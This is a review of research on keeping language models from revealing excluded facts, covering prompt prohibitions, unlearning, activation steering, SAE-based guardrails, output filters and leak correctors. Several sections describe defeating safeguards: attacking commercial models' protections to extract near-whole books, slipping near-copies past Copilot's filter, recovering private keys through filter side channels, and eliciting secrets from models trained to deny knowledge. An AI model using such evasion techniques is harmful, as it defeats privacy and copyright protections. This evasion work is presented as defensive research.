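People who try not to think of a white bear often think of it more, an effect that psychologists call ironic rebound. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for something similar in nine open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. Each of their roughly 5,000 prompts introduced a subject, told the model not to mention a certain word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. One prompt asked for a piece about farm animals that did not mention sheep, then added a sentence about cows and pigs. The researchers measured how likely the forbidden word was to come next:

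rebound = log₂ P(X | this distractor) − average of log₂ P(X | the longest distractors)

X is the forbidden word, and the longest distractors are the top 5% by length. The result is in bits, and each bit doubles the word's probability. A positive value means the word is more likely here than far from the instruction.

Averaged over all distractor lengths, the rebound in eight of the nine models was between 0.21 and 4.35 bits, depending on the model and the kind of distractor. At 4.35 bits, the word was about 20 times as likely as in the baseline. In the ninth model, GPT-OSS-20B, the average was 0.15 bits or less.

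Mann and colleagues conclude that rebound grows with longer distractors and with text related to the subject, but their detailed results only partly support this. Related text caused the largest average rebound in five of the nine models. In the eight models with a clear effect, rebound fell to half its peak while the distractors were still among the shortest quarter, so longer text seems to have weakened it.

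The rebound experiment's baseline is a bigger problem. Its neutral prompts left out the instruction, and no prompts mentioned the word without forbidding it. Models tend to repeat words they have just read, so the increase could come from the mention rather than the prohibition. The researchers also measured probabilities and did not check whether the models went on to write the word.

For *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) wrote 136 prompts that might bring up one of 17 concepts, such as knives, passwords and self-harm. Each prompt had five versions: one left the concept out, one asked for it, one forbade it by name, one forbade a description of it, and one forbade something unrelated.

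Ramnauth and Scassellati trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect each concept in the model's hidden states. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 0.26 when the prompt left the concept out, 0.85 when the prompt forbade it, and 0.87 when the prompt asked for it. The scores had the same order in Llama, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B when the prompt forbade only a description. The prohibition left the concept easy to detect, but usually less so than a plain mention did. The researchers say this is not a full white-bear effect, which would require the forbidden concept to score highest.

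High scores are unsurprising when the probe reads the hidden states of the words that name the concept. The hidden state at the last token is more informative because the model uses it to choose what to write next. At that token, the forbidden concept stood out most in the third layer, where it scored 0.67, compared with 0.39 when the prompt didn't mention it. The difference shrank in deeper layers, while a concept that the prompt asked for stayed prominent in them.

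The researchers then compared the models' answers with the concept, using a score for similarity of meaning:

| Prompt | Similarity to the concept | Answers naming the concept | Answers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the concept out | 0.275 | 10.0% | 408 |
| Asks for the concept | 0.395 | 48.3% | 408 |
| Forbids the concept by name | 0.284 | 0% | 375 |
| Forbids a description of it | 0.282 | 0% | 380 |
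| Forbids something unrelated | 0.299 | 12.3% | 408 |

The zeros may result from the method, because the researchers excluded from their analysis any answer that named a forbidden concept. If all 33 answers missing from the third row were excluded for this reason, the true rate was about 8%, slightly below the 10% with no instruction.

Forbidding a concept by name also moved the answers slightly closer to it in meaning. In matched prompts the difference was 0.012, a tenth of the effect of asking for the concept. But the answers were even closer to the concept when the prompt forbade something unrelated, so the shift may have little to do with the forbidden concept.

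Individual answers show more clearly how a model can reveal a topic without naming it. When told not to discuss self-harm, the models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care instead. Similarly, a model that avoids the words "civil engineer" by writing about related subjects could still reveal what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does.

### Training a model to obey the prohibition

In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) measured how much an instruction to avoid a topic reduces mentions of it in a model's answers, then trained models to mention it less. In their tests, the system prompt names one thing to avoid and a similar thing to discuss instead. For example, an assistant for applicants to British universities should not bring up American ones.

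They made their training data in four steps:

1. GPT-4 listed about 2,500 pairs of alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas.
2. Another model, StableBeluga2, planned and wrote conversations in which the assistant ends up mentioning the forbidden member of the pair.
3. The same model criticised the assistant's last reply and rewrote it without the mention.
4. Filters removed conversations in which the mention came too early, was missing from the original reply or was still there in the revised one.

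This produced 162,000 conversations, each with an original reply and a revised one, so nobody has to rank the answers. The researchers call the method Direct Principle Feedback. It uses the same kind of loss as AltPO, with the revised reply as the better answer and the original as the worse one. AltPO trains a model to avoid particular facts, but here the forbidden subject changes between conversations, so the model has to learn to avoid whatever the system prompt forbids. The test used pairs that were not in the training data.

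| Model | Mentions without the instruction | Mentions with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the instruction did not help the larger OpenHermes model avoid the topic and may have made the smaller one slightly worse at it. After training, the instruction cut mentions by about half, and scores on general tests barely changed. The effect of a prohibition therefore depends heavily on how well the model has learned to follow instructions, which may be why studies of different models disagree about rebound.

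These rates come from old models. The test was also harder than everyday use, because the researchers designed the conversations to lead to the forbidden subject and users sometimes asked about it directly. Even so, a 15% failure rate would be far too high for a private fact. The researchers left open whether the training would work for a whole category of subjects or for two prohibitions at once.

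### Models trained to keep a secret

Developers can also train a model to keep one particular secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, did this to test ways of getting such secrets out. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- **A secret word.** Gemma 2 9B learned to give hints about a word without ever saying it. The word itself did not appear in the training data, so the model had to infer it from about 300 conversations.
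- **The user's gender.** Another version of Gemma learned from 500 questions and answers to give advice that assumed the user was a woman, or in other versions a man. It also learned to say that it did not know the user's gender.
- **A hidden instruction.** Llama 3.3 70B learned to follow instructions that arrived in an encoded form, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing what they said.

The training data for each model also included questions that pressed for the secret, with replies that didn't reveal it. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The best techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and for the user's gender, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. In these techniques, the tester supplies part of the conversation and the model continues the text. One is based on the idea that training ties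 secrecy to the assistant's role, so the model may reveal the secret when it writes another part of the conversation.

The same techniques mostly failed on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Combining them worked better. Information from the hidden states also helped the guesser, but less than the best attacks did.

Keeping a secret is harder when the model has to act on it. The gender model's advice depends on the user's gender, so a careful reader could infer the gender from ordinary answers. A sales assistant that sets its prices from a confidential cost figure would have the same problem. The profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is less likely to leak this way, because the model almost never needs it to answer a question about something else.

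### Unlearning through the prompt

A prompt can also contain examples that imitate forgetting. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, proposed this for people who can send text to a model but can't change its weights. Their method, ICUL, builds the prompt in three parts:

1. The examples to forget, each with its correct label replaced by a different one.
2. Other examples from the same kind of data, with their correct labels.
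3. The user's question.

Suppose a model has learned from a customer's record that her score is positive. The prompt lists her record with the score "neutral", followed by other customers' records with their true scores. The false score lowers the model's confidence in her true one, ideally to that of a model never trained on her record. The other records keep the model from becoming less accurate about other customers.

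The method removes nothing from the model, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest it as a patch until the developer can update or retrain the model. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) criticises it for testing how a model classifies text rather than what it knows, and argues that producing a wrong answer is not the same as forgetting. The method would also be hard to use in practice. For Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the developer would have to put questions about her family, with false answers, at the start of every conversation. Each further person would make the prompt longer, and anyone who obtained it would have a list of everyone who had asked for deletion.

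Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, replaced the written examples with vectors. A model turns each token of its input into a vector before processing it. Their method, SPUL, places between 10 and 50 additional vectors alongside those of the user's question. They do not correspond to any words. Training adjusts only these vectors and leaves the model's weights alone, using the loss

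L = L_forget + α · L_retain + β · L_KL

L_forget is low when the model answers questions from the forget set with a neutral label such as "unknown", and L_retain is low when it answers questions from the retain set correctly. L_KL measures how much the added vectors change the model's probabilities on the retain set, and α and β set the weight of each term.

In Llama 2 7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so 50 vectors contain about 200,000, compared with the model's seven billion weights. A company could keep one copy of the model and use different vectors for different deletion requests. But calculating the gradients to train the vectors requires access to the weights, so a customer who can only send text to the model can't train them. The researchers tested SPUL on judging the sentiment of reviews and on multiple-choice questions, where one word or letter is a complete answer. This may partly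 explain why, as the forget set grew, SPUL and ICUL fell so far behind methods that change the weights on TOFU, which requires written answers.

### Steering the hidden states

Activation steering changes the model's hidden states while it writes. The developer collects prompts that bring out a behaviour and prompts that suppress it, averages the hidden states for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction, v, which the developer adds at one layer:

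h′ = h + α · n · v

Here h is the original hidden state, α sets the steering strength, and n adjusts for differences in scale between layers. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. To exclude a topic, a developer could steer the model toward refusal or away from the direction for the topic. Steering avoids the main drawback of an instruction because the prompt doesn't have to mention the topic.

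Activation steering usually changes the model's activations at every token, whatever the user asks, so it can have side effects on any answer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these side effects for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered one behaviour at a time, at five strengths, and had another model score the answers on all 67. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for only 47 to 52 of the 67, depending on the model.

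Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering in a random direction changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so noise from disturbing the model does not explain the side effects.

About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became longer and more helpful or shorter and more reserved. The effects were often asymmetric. Steering Gemma 3 4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Developers sometimes check for side effects by measuring how similar two steering directions are. Similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict these asymmetries, and it explained at most 23% of the variation in the side effects.

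Ong and colleagues could use the unsteered model to forecast some of the damage that steering would cause. For major side effects, they correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become stronger or weaker 68% to 78% of the time. They studied general behaviours such as thoroughness and refusal, so their figures don't show what happens when a developer steers a model away from a single topic.

Standard knowledge tests can miss these problems. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering usually changed scores on two such tests by less than 5 percentage points, but made attacks on the models' safety training more successful. A developer who steers a model away from one topic should check that its other protections still work.

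### Clamping features when the topic comes up

Sparse autoencoders offer a more selective kind of steering. They express a hidden state as a sum of features, most of which are inactive at any given moment:

h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each v is a feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Clamping a feature replaces its activity with a fixed value. Setting fⱼ to −c changes the hidden state by −(fⱼ + c)·vⱼ, so clamping is steering along that feature's direction.

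In 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy clamped features related to hazardous biology whenever they became active. As Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, this damaged the model's general abilities, because a feature that responds to hazardous text may also respond to a word in a harmless sentence. Their own method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, first decides whether the whole text is about the topic:

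ρ(x) = tokens in x with at least one selected feature active / all tokens in x

If ρ exceeds a threshold, the method clamps the selected features at every token. Otherwise, it leaves the model unchanged. The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary Wikipedia passages fall below it, so about one in twenty still triggers the clamp. Because ρ is a proportion, a short question about the topic at the end of a long harmless document might not raise ρ above the threshold.

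In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) used ten features that are common in hazardous biology papers and rare in harmless ones as triggers for clamping a different feature. If any of the ten rises above a small threshold, the program sets the other feature to −500. An automatic labelling tool associated that feature with refusal, but a large negative value should, if anything, make refusal less likely. The method probably works by disrupting the model, since its answers to hazardous questions were gibberish when the researchers attacked it.

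*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIA, the most recent of these methods, which uses the features only to detect the topic and doesn't clamp any of them. As the model writes, a program records how often each feature has been active, its highest value so far, and its highest value in the first 64 tokens. A simple classifier combines these numbers into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the answer becomes "I don't know". Otherwise the model continues as normal.

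| Method and model | Hazardous questions, before → after | General knowledge, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Biology: 58.6% → 27.2% | 57.1% → 53.5% |
| Muhamed and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B chat version | Biology: 100% → 29.6% | 100% → 99.3% |
| ARIA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Cybersecurity: 32.8% → 0% | 36.0% → 35.5% |
| ARIA, Gemma 3 1B | Cybersecurity: 32.2% → 0% | 35.9% → 34.5% |

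The rows are not directly comparable because Muhamed and colleagues kept only the questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options, so their scores start at 100%. On these questions, the score fell to 50.0% with RMU and 59.2% with the earlier clamping method. Both biology studies measured general knowledge using questions on history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so they provide little evidence about the effect on harmless biology.

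ARIA's scores of 0% are a good result for the detector, but they don't show that the method could hide the knowledge of a more capable model. A reply of "I don't know" counts as wrong, so a score of 0% means that the detector caught essentially every question the model would have got right, including lucky guesses. However, both models started only 7 or 8 points above chance, so they had little knowledge of cybersecurity to hide.

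Li and colleagues prove two limits on the errors of a system like this:

average leakage ≤ (share of forget-set text that the detector misses) · (largest possible leak)

average damage ≤ (share of retain-set text that triggers it) · (largest possible damage)

The first limit assumes that the replacement answer never leaks, a reasonable assumption for "I don't know". Both limits are averages over particular sets of text, so they can help a developer estimate accidental leaks but not elicited ones.

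ARIA's results on TOFU depend heavily on its detector. Gemma's answers about the forgotten authors scored 37.1% on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, before ARIA and 28.6% after it. An answer of "I don't know" shares almost no words with the correct one, so the detector probably missed most of the questions. On a version of TOFU for models that write out their reasoning, the DeepSeek model scored above 97% for forgetting in both its reasoning and its answers. The method can therefore work well on one model and poorly on another, even when the excluded topic is similar.

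The detector can also learn the wrong signal. Several harmless questions triggered ARIA because of a feature that responds to confident openings such as "The correct answer is". Such openings were common in the forget set, so the detector had partly learned to recognize a style of writing. The developers could trace the error to one feature, which would be much harder if they had changed the model's weights instead.

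A detector that reads hidden states might recognise the indirect question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, because it does not need her name to appear in the text. But sparse autoencoders learn their features from general text, and a little-known author is unlikely to have her own feature. Khoriaty and colleagues say that training and labelling an autoencoder is slow and expensive, so these methods are practical mainly for models that already have one.

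ARIA held up well against attacks that left the detector in place. Its score on hazardous questions never rose above 0.25% in tests with 64 answers to each question, reworded prompts and further fine-tuning. ARIA does not protect a model whose weights are public. Khoriaty and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can easily remove the added code.

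## Blocking answers that match excluded text

An operator can also check the answer and leave the hidden states alone. The simplest output filter compares each draft answer with a stored list of names or passages and blocks the answer if it matches. It needs no training and works with any model.

The hard part is deciding what to put on the list. The excluded fact about Hsiao Yun-Hwa is that her father is a civil engineer. Listing "civil engineer" would also block careers advice, and listing her name would block answers to harmless questions about her books. Listing the full sentence "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer" would block almost nothing else, but the same fact in any other wording would get through.

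### Searching a whole corpus with a Bloom filter

A program can search a short list in an instant. Stopping a model from copying anything in its training data is harder, because the program has to compare each answer with hundreds of gigabytes of text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built a filter called MemFree that does this while the model writes. It looks for 10-grams, which are runs of ten consecutive tokens:

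1. Before anyone uses the model, a program stores 10-grams from the training data. In the main tests it stored only those that occur at least ten times, since models mostly memorise repeated text.
2. Whenever the model proposes a token, the program looks up the 10-gram that ends with it.
3. If the store contains that 10-gram, the program rules out the token and the model picks another.

An operator could instead reject the finished answer and ask for a new one. But a model that assigns a very high probability to a memorised passage may produce it on every attempt.

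The store is a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a phrase, the program runs it through several hash functions, formulas that each turn text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a phrase, it calculates the positions again. The filter does not contain the phrase if any of those bits is 0, and probably does if they are all 1.

Here is a tiny filter with ten bits, numbered 0 to 9, and two hash functions. The positions are invented for the example.

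| Phrase | Positions | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her father is a civil engineer" | 1 and 4 | Add | Bits 1 and 4 become 1 |
| "the committee adjourned at noon" | 4 and 8 | Add | Bit 8 becomes 1; bit 4 already is |
| "the train leaves at six" | 3 and 8 | Check | Bit 3 is 0, so there is no match |
| "add the flour and stir" | 1 and 8 | Check | Both bits are 1, so the program reports a match |

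The last result is a false positive. Nobody added the phrase about flour, but the two earlier phrases happened to set both of its bits. A Bloom filter never misses a phrase that was added to it, because its bits never change back to 0.

The space it needs depends on the false positive rate, f:

bits per stored phrase = −ln(f) / (ln 2)²

At a rate of 1%, this comes to about 9.6 bits for a phrase of any length. Ippolito and colleagues needed 1.6 gigabytes for the Pile, a public training collection of about 800 gigabytes. That 1.6 gigabytes is enough for roughly 1.3 billion 10-grams. Storing every 10-gram, including those that occur only once, would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. One processor core made 10,000 checks in about 50 milliseconds.

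False positives add up over a long answer. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false positive, a 50-token answer has a 39% chance of at least one. This hardly matters in MemFree, where the model picks another token, but it would make a filter that blocks the whole answer unusable. Reducing the rate to one in a million takes only three times as many bits.

Genuine matches with harmless text are harder to avoid. When Ippolito and colleagues checked the correct answers to some standard tests, most tests had a match rate only slightly above the expected 1%. The match rate was 3% for summaries of American bills, partly because the names of laws can be more than ten tokens long, and 43% for one set of Russian texts. The model's vocabulary was built for English and splits Russian into many small pieces, so ten tokens may cover only a few common words.

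### Near-copies that pass

MemFree stops almost all exact copying. A GPT-Neo model with six billion parameters reproduced more than 12,000 test passages word for word without the filter and four with it. The filter did not contain those four because they occurred fewer than ten times in the training data.

However, the model often produced a near-copy instead, with a misspelling, different punctuation, or "&" in place of "and". This is not deliberate evasion, because when the program blocks the most likely token, the next most likely is often a variant of it, and the model can then return to the memorised passage. If every tenth token differs, no 10-gram matches, even though 90% of the passage is the same.

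To estimate how much an exact filter misses, Ippolito and colleagues counted near-copies in the output of unfiltered models. They defined a near-copy as a passage scoring above 0.75 on BLEU, which measures shared wording from 0 to 1. In the worst case, including near-copies doubled the number of memorised passages, so an exact filter would have missed half of them. They caution that the threshold could count too many passages or too few.

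### GitHub Copilot

GitHub's Copilot assistant suggests code as programmers type. In June 2022, GitHub gave users an option to block suggestions that matched at least 150 characters of public code, ignoring whitespace, according to its *Preview* (2022).

Ippolito and colleagues got near-copies past this filter by changing the style of the code they gave Copilot. For example, when the variables had French names, Copilot completed a famous function using French names, and the filter did not block it. The researchers did this deliberately, but a French programmer might evade the filter unintentionally.

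In other cases, they gave Copilot the unchanged beginning of widely copied text, and it continued with small differences in capitals, spacing or wording that were enough to avoid a match. One such text was the standard notice that programmers put at the top of software released under the GNU General Public License. Anyone who starts typing that notice could get a near-copy by accident. The researchers give examples but no rate, so we don't know how often this happened. Anyone may copy a licence notice, but the same failure with a company's private code would be more serious.

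A filter can catch some near-copies by converting the answer and the excluded text to lower case and removing spaces and punctuation before comparing them. This would not catch copies with renamed variables or synonyms.

According to GitHub, Copilot now compares each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so the check can miss recent code. It also does not cover private repositories or code published elsewhere. Typically, less than 1% of suggestions match.

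GitHub (2023) also let users choose between blocking a match and seeing it with its sources. Many matches are harmless. For example, GitHub recommends testing the feature by asking for FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that many people have solved in the same way. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the version of Copilot that works on its own does not block matches, even if the user has chosen to block them. It keeps the matching code and links to the original in its log.

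This makes sense for open-source licences, because the programmer can credit the source or remove the code. It would be the wrong design for excluded information, since the user would get both the text and directions to its source.

### Whole books from commercial models

Aerni and colleagues found that long copied passages are rare when people use chat models for everyday tasks, but the results are very different when someone asks for a particular book. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening passage from a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more.

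They measured the result as

near-verbatim recall = words in long matching blocks / words in the book

A program finds the blocks by first looking for runs of words that are identical in the book and the output. It joins runs that are no more than two words apart and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins blocks up to ten words apart and keeps only those with at least 100 matching words. Two runs of 60 words with one changed word between them would each fail a 100-word test for exact copying, but this method counts them as one block with 120 matching words.

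These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Did the researchers have to attack its safeguards? | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

All of these leaks were elicited, but a plain request was enough for Gemini and Grok. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

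The figures come from the best run for each model, with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The researchers also mostly chose books that an earlier study had found another model, Llama 3.1 70B, had heavily memorised. Even so, most of their attempts on the 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers notified the companies.

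Ahmed and colleagues report that short answers were important for getting past output filters. A filter that checks one answer at a time can let through dozens of short passages that together make up a chapter. An operator who has the protected books could prevent this by running the block-joining procedure on the whole conversation and ending the conversation when the total matched text gets too high. This would also catch near-copies, but not a detailed plot summary.

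Blocking the output may also not be enough to avoid copyright infringement, because a German court has ruled that text memorised in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal when the study appeared.

### How a block reveals what it protects

A filter built from private text can disclose that text. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, explain how, using a filter that blocks everything in the training data:

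1. If the system outputs a piece of text, that text was not in the training data, because the filter would have blocked it.
2. If the system does not output the text, either the filter blocked it or the model thought it unlikely.
3. To rule out the second explanation, a tester writes a prompt after which any capable model would produce the text. If it still doesn't appear, the filter almost certainly blocked it, so it was in the training data.

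The test is even simpler when users can switch the filter off, because they can compare the answers with and without it.

Someone who knows how a secret document begins can use the same test to recover the rest, by trying each possible next token and keeping the one the filter blocks. Debenedetti and colleagues tried this with GPT-Neo and a Bloom filter of 20-token sequences from its training data. They added 1,000 private keys, which are long random strings that give access to computers, to the filter but never trained the model on them.

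The test correctly identified whether a token was the next one in a key more than 99.9% of the time. But with over 10,000 possible tokens at each step, even a 0.1% error rate would produce about ten wrong candidates. The researchers' program tried common tokens first and followed each candidate until it reached a dead end. It recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. The success rate was almost the same for models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, as we would expect if the information came from the filter, which was the only part of the system that contained the keys.

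The researchers also tested Copilot, whose filter they could not inspect. They took changes that programmers had made to a popular project over several years and checked which ones Copilot could still produce with the filter on. It could produce every change they tested from after October 2021, so GitHub probably last collected the training data that month. The same test would reveal little about private data today. GitHub says that Copilot compares suggestions with public code, so a match would show only that the code is public.

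Formal privacy guarantees do not prevent this kind of leak. Training with differential privacy, for example, limits how much any single document can affect the model, but Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this limit does not cover a filter added later.

An operator might notice 340,000 queries, but extracting a fact with few possible values would take far fewer. Suppose a filter blocks the sentence "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer" but allows the same sentence with "florist" or "dentist". A user who asks the model to repeat the sentence with 100 different professions can see which one is blocked. The operator can prevent this by blocking every statement about the father's profession, whether true or false. The user can then tell that the topic is protected, but not what the profession is.

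### The names ChatGPT would not say

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, delete it when it reached the name, and display "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). Users soon found other names that had the same effect, including the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain and the Australian mayor Brian Hood.

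OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and it removed the block. In early December the other names still caused the error, according to The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*.

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the errors to a fixed list of names in an output filter. The names caused no trouble for developers who used OpenAI's models through its API, so the block must have been in the ChatGPT product and not in the models. Ars Technica thought the list probably began with Hood. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter the false claims. Techdirt, in *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*,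 considered this explanation little more than speculation, and OpenAI did not discuss individual cases.

Names are poor filter terms because many people can share one. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list, which ChatGPT would refuse if the list included a pupil called David Mayer. Anyone could also stop ChatGPT from processing a web page by putting a blocked name on it.

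The block also drew the attention that a privacy measure is supposed to prevent. People tried to work out which David Mayer it was meant to protect. Some suggested the film producer David Mayer de Rothschild, who said he had not asked for it. Others suggested a theatre professor who had died in 2023. Newspapers retold how he had struggled with travel and payments because a Chechen rebel had used his name as an alias. To explain the other blocked names, reporters repeated the false accusations against Hood and Turley.

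Blocking Hsiao Yun-Hwa's name could draw the same attention without hiding the fact, because the indirect question and its answer don't have to include her name.

### Which content suits matching

Matching works best for content that is useful only in one exact form, such as a password or a private key. A password with one wrong character doesn't work, so missing a near-copy does little harm. Long random strings also almost never appear by chance, so false alarms are rare. The operator still has to protect the filter's list of excluded text and should limit how many guesses a user can make.

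Telephone numbers are a little harder to match because people space them differently or write them in words, but a program can convert the common variants to one form before comparing them. For copyrighted passages, the operator needs near-exact matching over the whole conversation, with a length threshold high enough to allow short quotations and stock phrases.

Matching is unsuitable for most private facts and for hazardous knowledge, because the harm comes from the meaning, and the same meaning can be worded in countless ways. For example, a filter would have to classify answers by meaning to catch a remark about the bridges that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father designed.

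## Detecting a leak in a draft answer and rewriting it

Unlike a string filter, a language model can recognise a fact that has been reworded. An operator can use a language model to check the user's question, the draft answer, or both. Checking only the question is simpler, because the program can act before the model has started the answer, but a question doesn't always show what its answer will contain.

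### Checking only the question

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ECO, a guardrail that works on questions. A small classifier estimates the probability that a question is about the excluded topic. If the probability passes a threshold, the program changes one number in the vector for each token, so the model answers a distorted version of the question. Other questions go through unchanged.

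The program chooses the strength of the distortion by trying slightly higher and lower values and moving towards whichever makes the model score more like one that never learned the topic. This needs no gradients from the model. Liu and colleagues applied ECO to 100 models with up to 236 billion parameters. They chose distortion over a standard refusal because they wanted to imitate a model retrained without the topic, and such a model would hardly ever give that refusal.

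ECO's classifier checks only the question. It can recognise a question that names Hsiao Yun-Hwa, but a question about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books" looks like any other question about writers. The draft answer contains "civil engineer" in both cases, so a check on the answer could catch the leak.

### How CURE checks an answer

CURE, the system from which the running example comes, works in four steps:

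1. The original model drafts an answer as usual.
2. A search program compares the question and the draft with a stored list of exclusions, each of which is a question with its answer. It picks out the few most relevant entries using BM25, a standard formula that favours entries sharing words with the search text, especially rare words.
3. A corrector reads the question, the draft and these entries, and decides whether the draft reveals any of them.
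4. If it does, the corrector rewrites the draft. Otherwise the user gets the draft unchanged.

The corrector is the original model with about 14 million extra weights, which the program attaches only for this check. To decide whether there is a leak, it computes one score for "yes" and one for "no":

leak probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_yes − z_no))

The detector reports a leak if the probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold. For example, if the score for "yes" is 2 points higher than the score for "no", the probability is 0.88, which would trigger a rewrite at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. A higher threshold triggers fewer rewrites of harmless answers but misses more leaks.

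The search keeps the check short even when the list is long. It also lets an operator handle a new deletion request by adding an entry to the list, whereas a question classifier usually needs more training.

### Training the corrector

Kim and colleagues trained the corrector on 6,508 school science questions and 1,800 questions about TOFU authors who were not in their tests. For the TOFU questions, GPT-4o wrote answers that leaked the facts, then revised them to remove the leak. The revisions often kept some of the leaked information, so the researchers ran each answer through their own leak test before labelling it.

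The corrector's training data pairs drafts with two sets of exclusions, one that matches the draft and one that doesn't. The same draft counts as a leak with the first set and as harmless with the second, so the corrector has to compare the draft with the exclusions it receives and can't simply learn which facts are sensitive. This is why it can work on facts that were not in its training data.

Training has two stages. In the first, one loss rewards the correct yes-or-no decision and another makes the safe revision more likely. Neither does enough to make the leaking draft less likely, so the second stage adds a preference loss similar to AltPO's:

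r(y) = log P(y) / min(|y|, |y₀|)

L = −log σ( β · [r(y*) − r(y₀)] − γ )

Here y₀ is the leaking draft, y* is the safe revision, and P(y) is the probability the corrector gives to a text y. The function σ is the one that turned the two scores into a leak probability, and β and γ are settings. The loss falls as the revision becomes more likely than the draft. Dividing by the length of the shorter text stops a revision from improving its score by being longer than the draft. Another term keeps the corrector from lowering the draft's probability so much that it starts writing gibberish.

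The first stage of training the corrector caused most of the drop in accuracy on WMDP. The unprotected model answered 49.5% of the questions correctly. An untrained corrector reduced this to 32.0%, the first stage of training to 2.4%, and the second to 1.3%.

### Results on direct and indirect questions

Kim and colleagues tested CURE on 20 TOFU authors with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They used the 400 original questions and five indirect versions of each, which GPT-4o wrote without naming the author.

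| Method | Direct questions that leaked | Indirect questions that leaked | Score on other fictional authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.25% | 15.60% | 0.995 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 58.50% | 22.35% | 0.865 |
| NPO | 8.50% | 3.15% | 0.486 |
| RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% | 0.991 |
| ECO | 12.75% | 13.85% | 0.980 |
| CURE | 2.25% | 4.80% | 0.995 |

CURE reduced leaks on indirect questions by 69.2%, compared with 11.2% for ECO and 6.7% for RMU. The starting leak rate was only 15.6% because an indirect question can fit many people. When asked about the father of a notable Azerbaijani fiction writer, for example, the unprotected model described a different writer's father.

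A model that had never learned about the 20 authors still leaked on 3.6% of the indirect questions, through guesses and patterns shared with other authors. Only about 12 of the original 15.6 percentage points therefore come from knowledge of the excluded facts. CURE removed 10.8 of those 12 points, or about 90%, compared with 69.2% when measured against all 15.6.

With NPO, the model leaked even less often, but its score on the other fictional authors fell by half. Instructing the model in the prompt that it knew nothing about the topic made indirect leaks more common. Naming the topic may have helped the model identify the person in the question.

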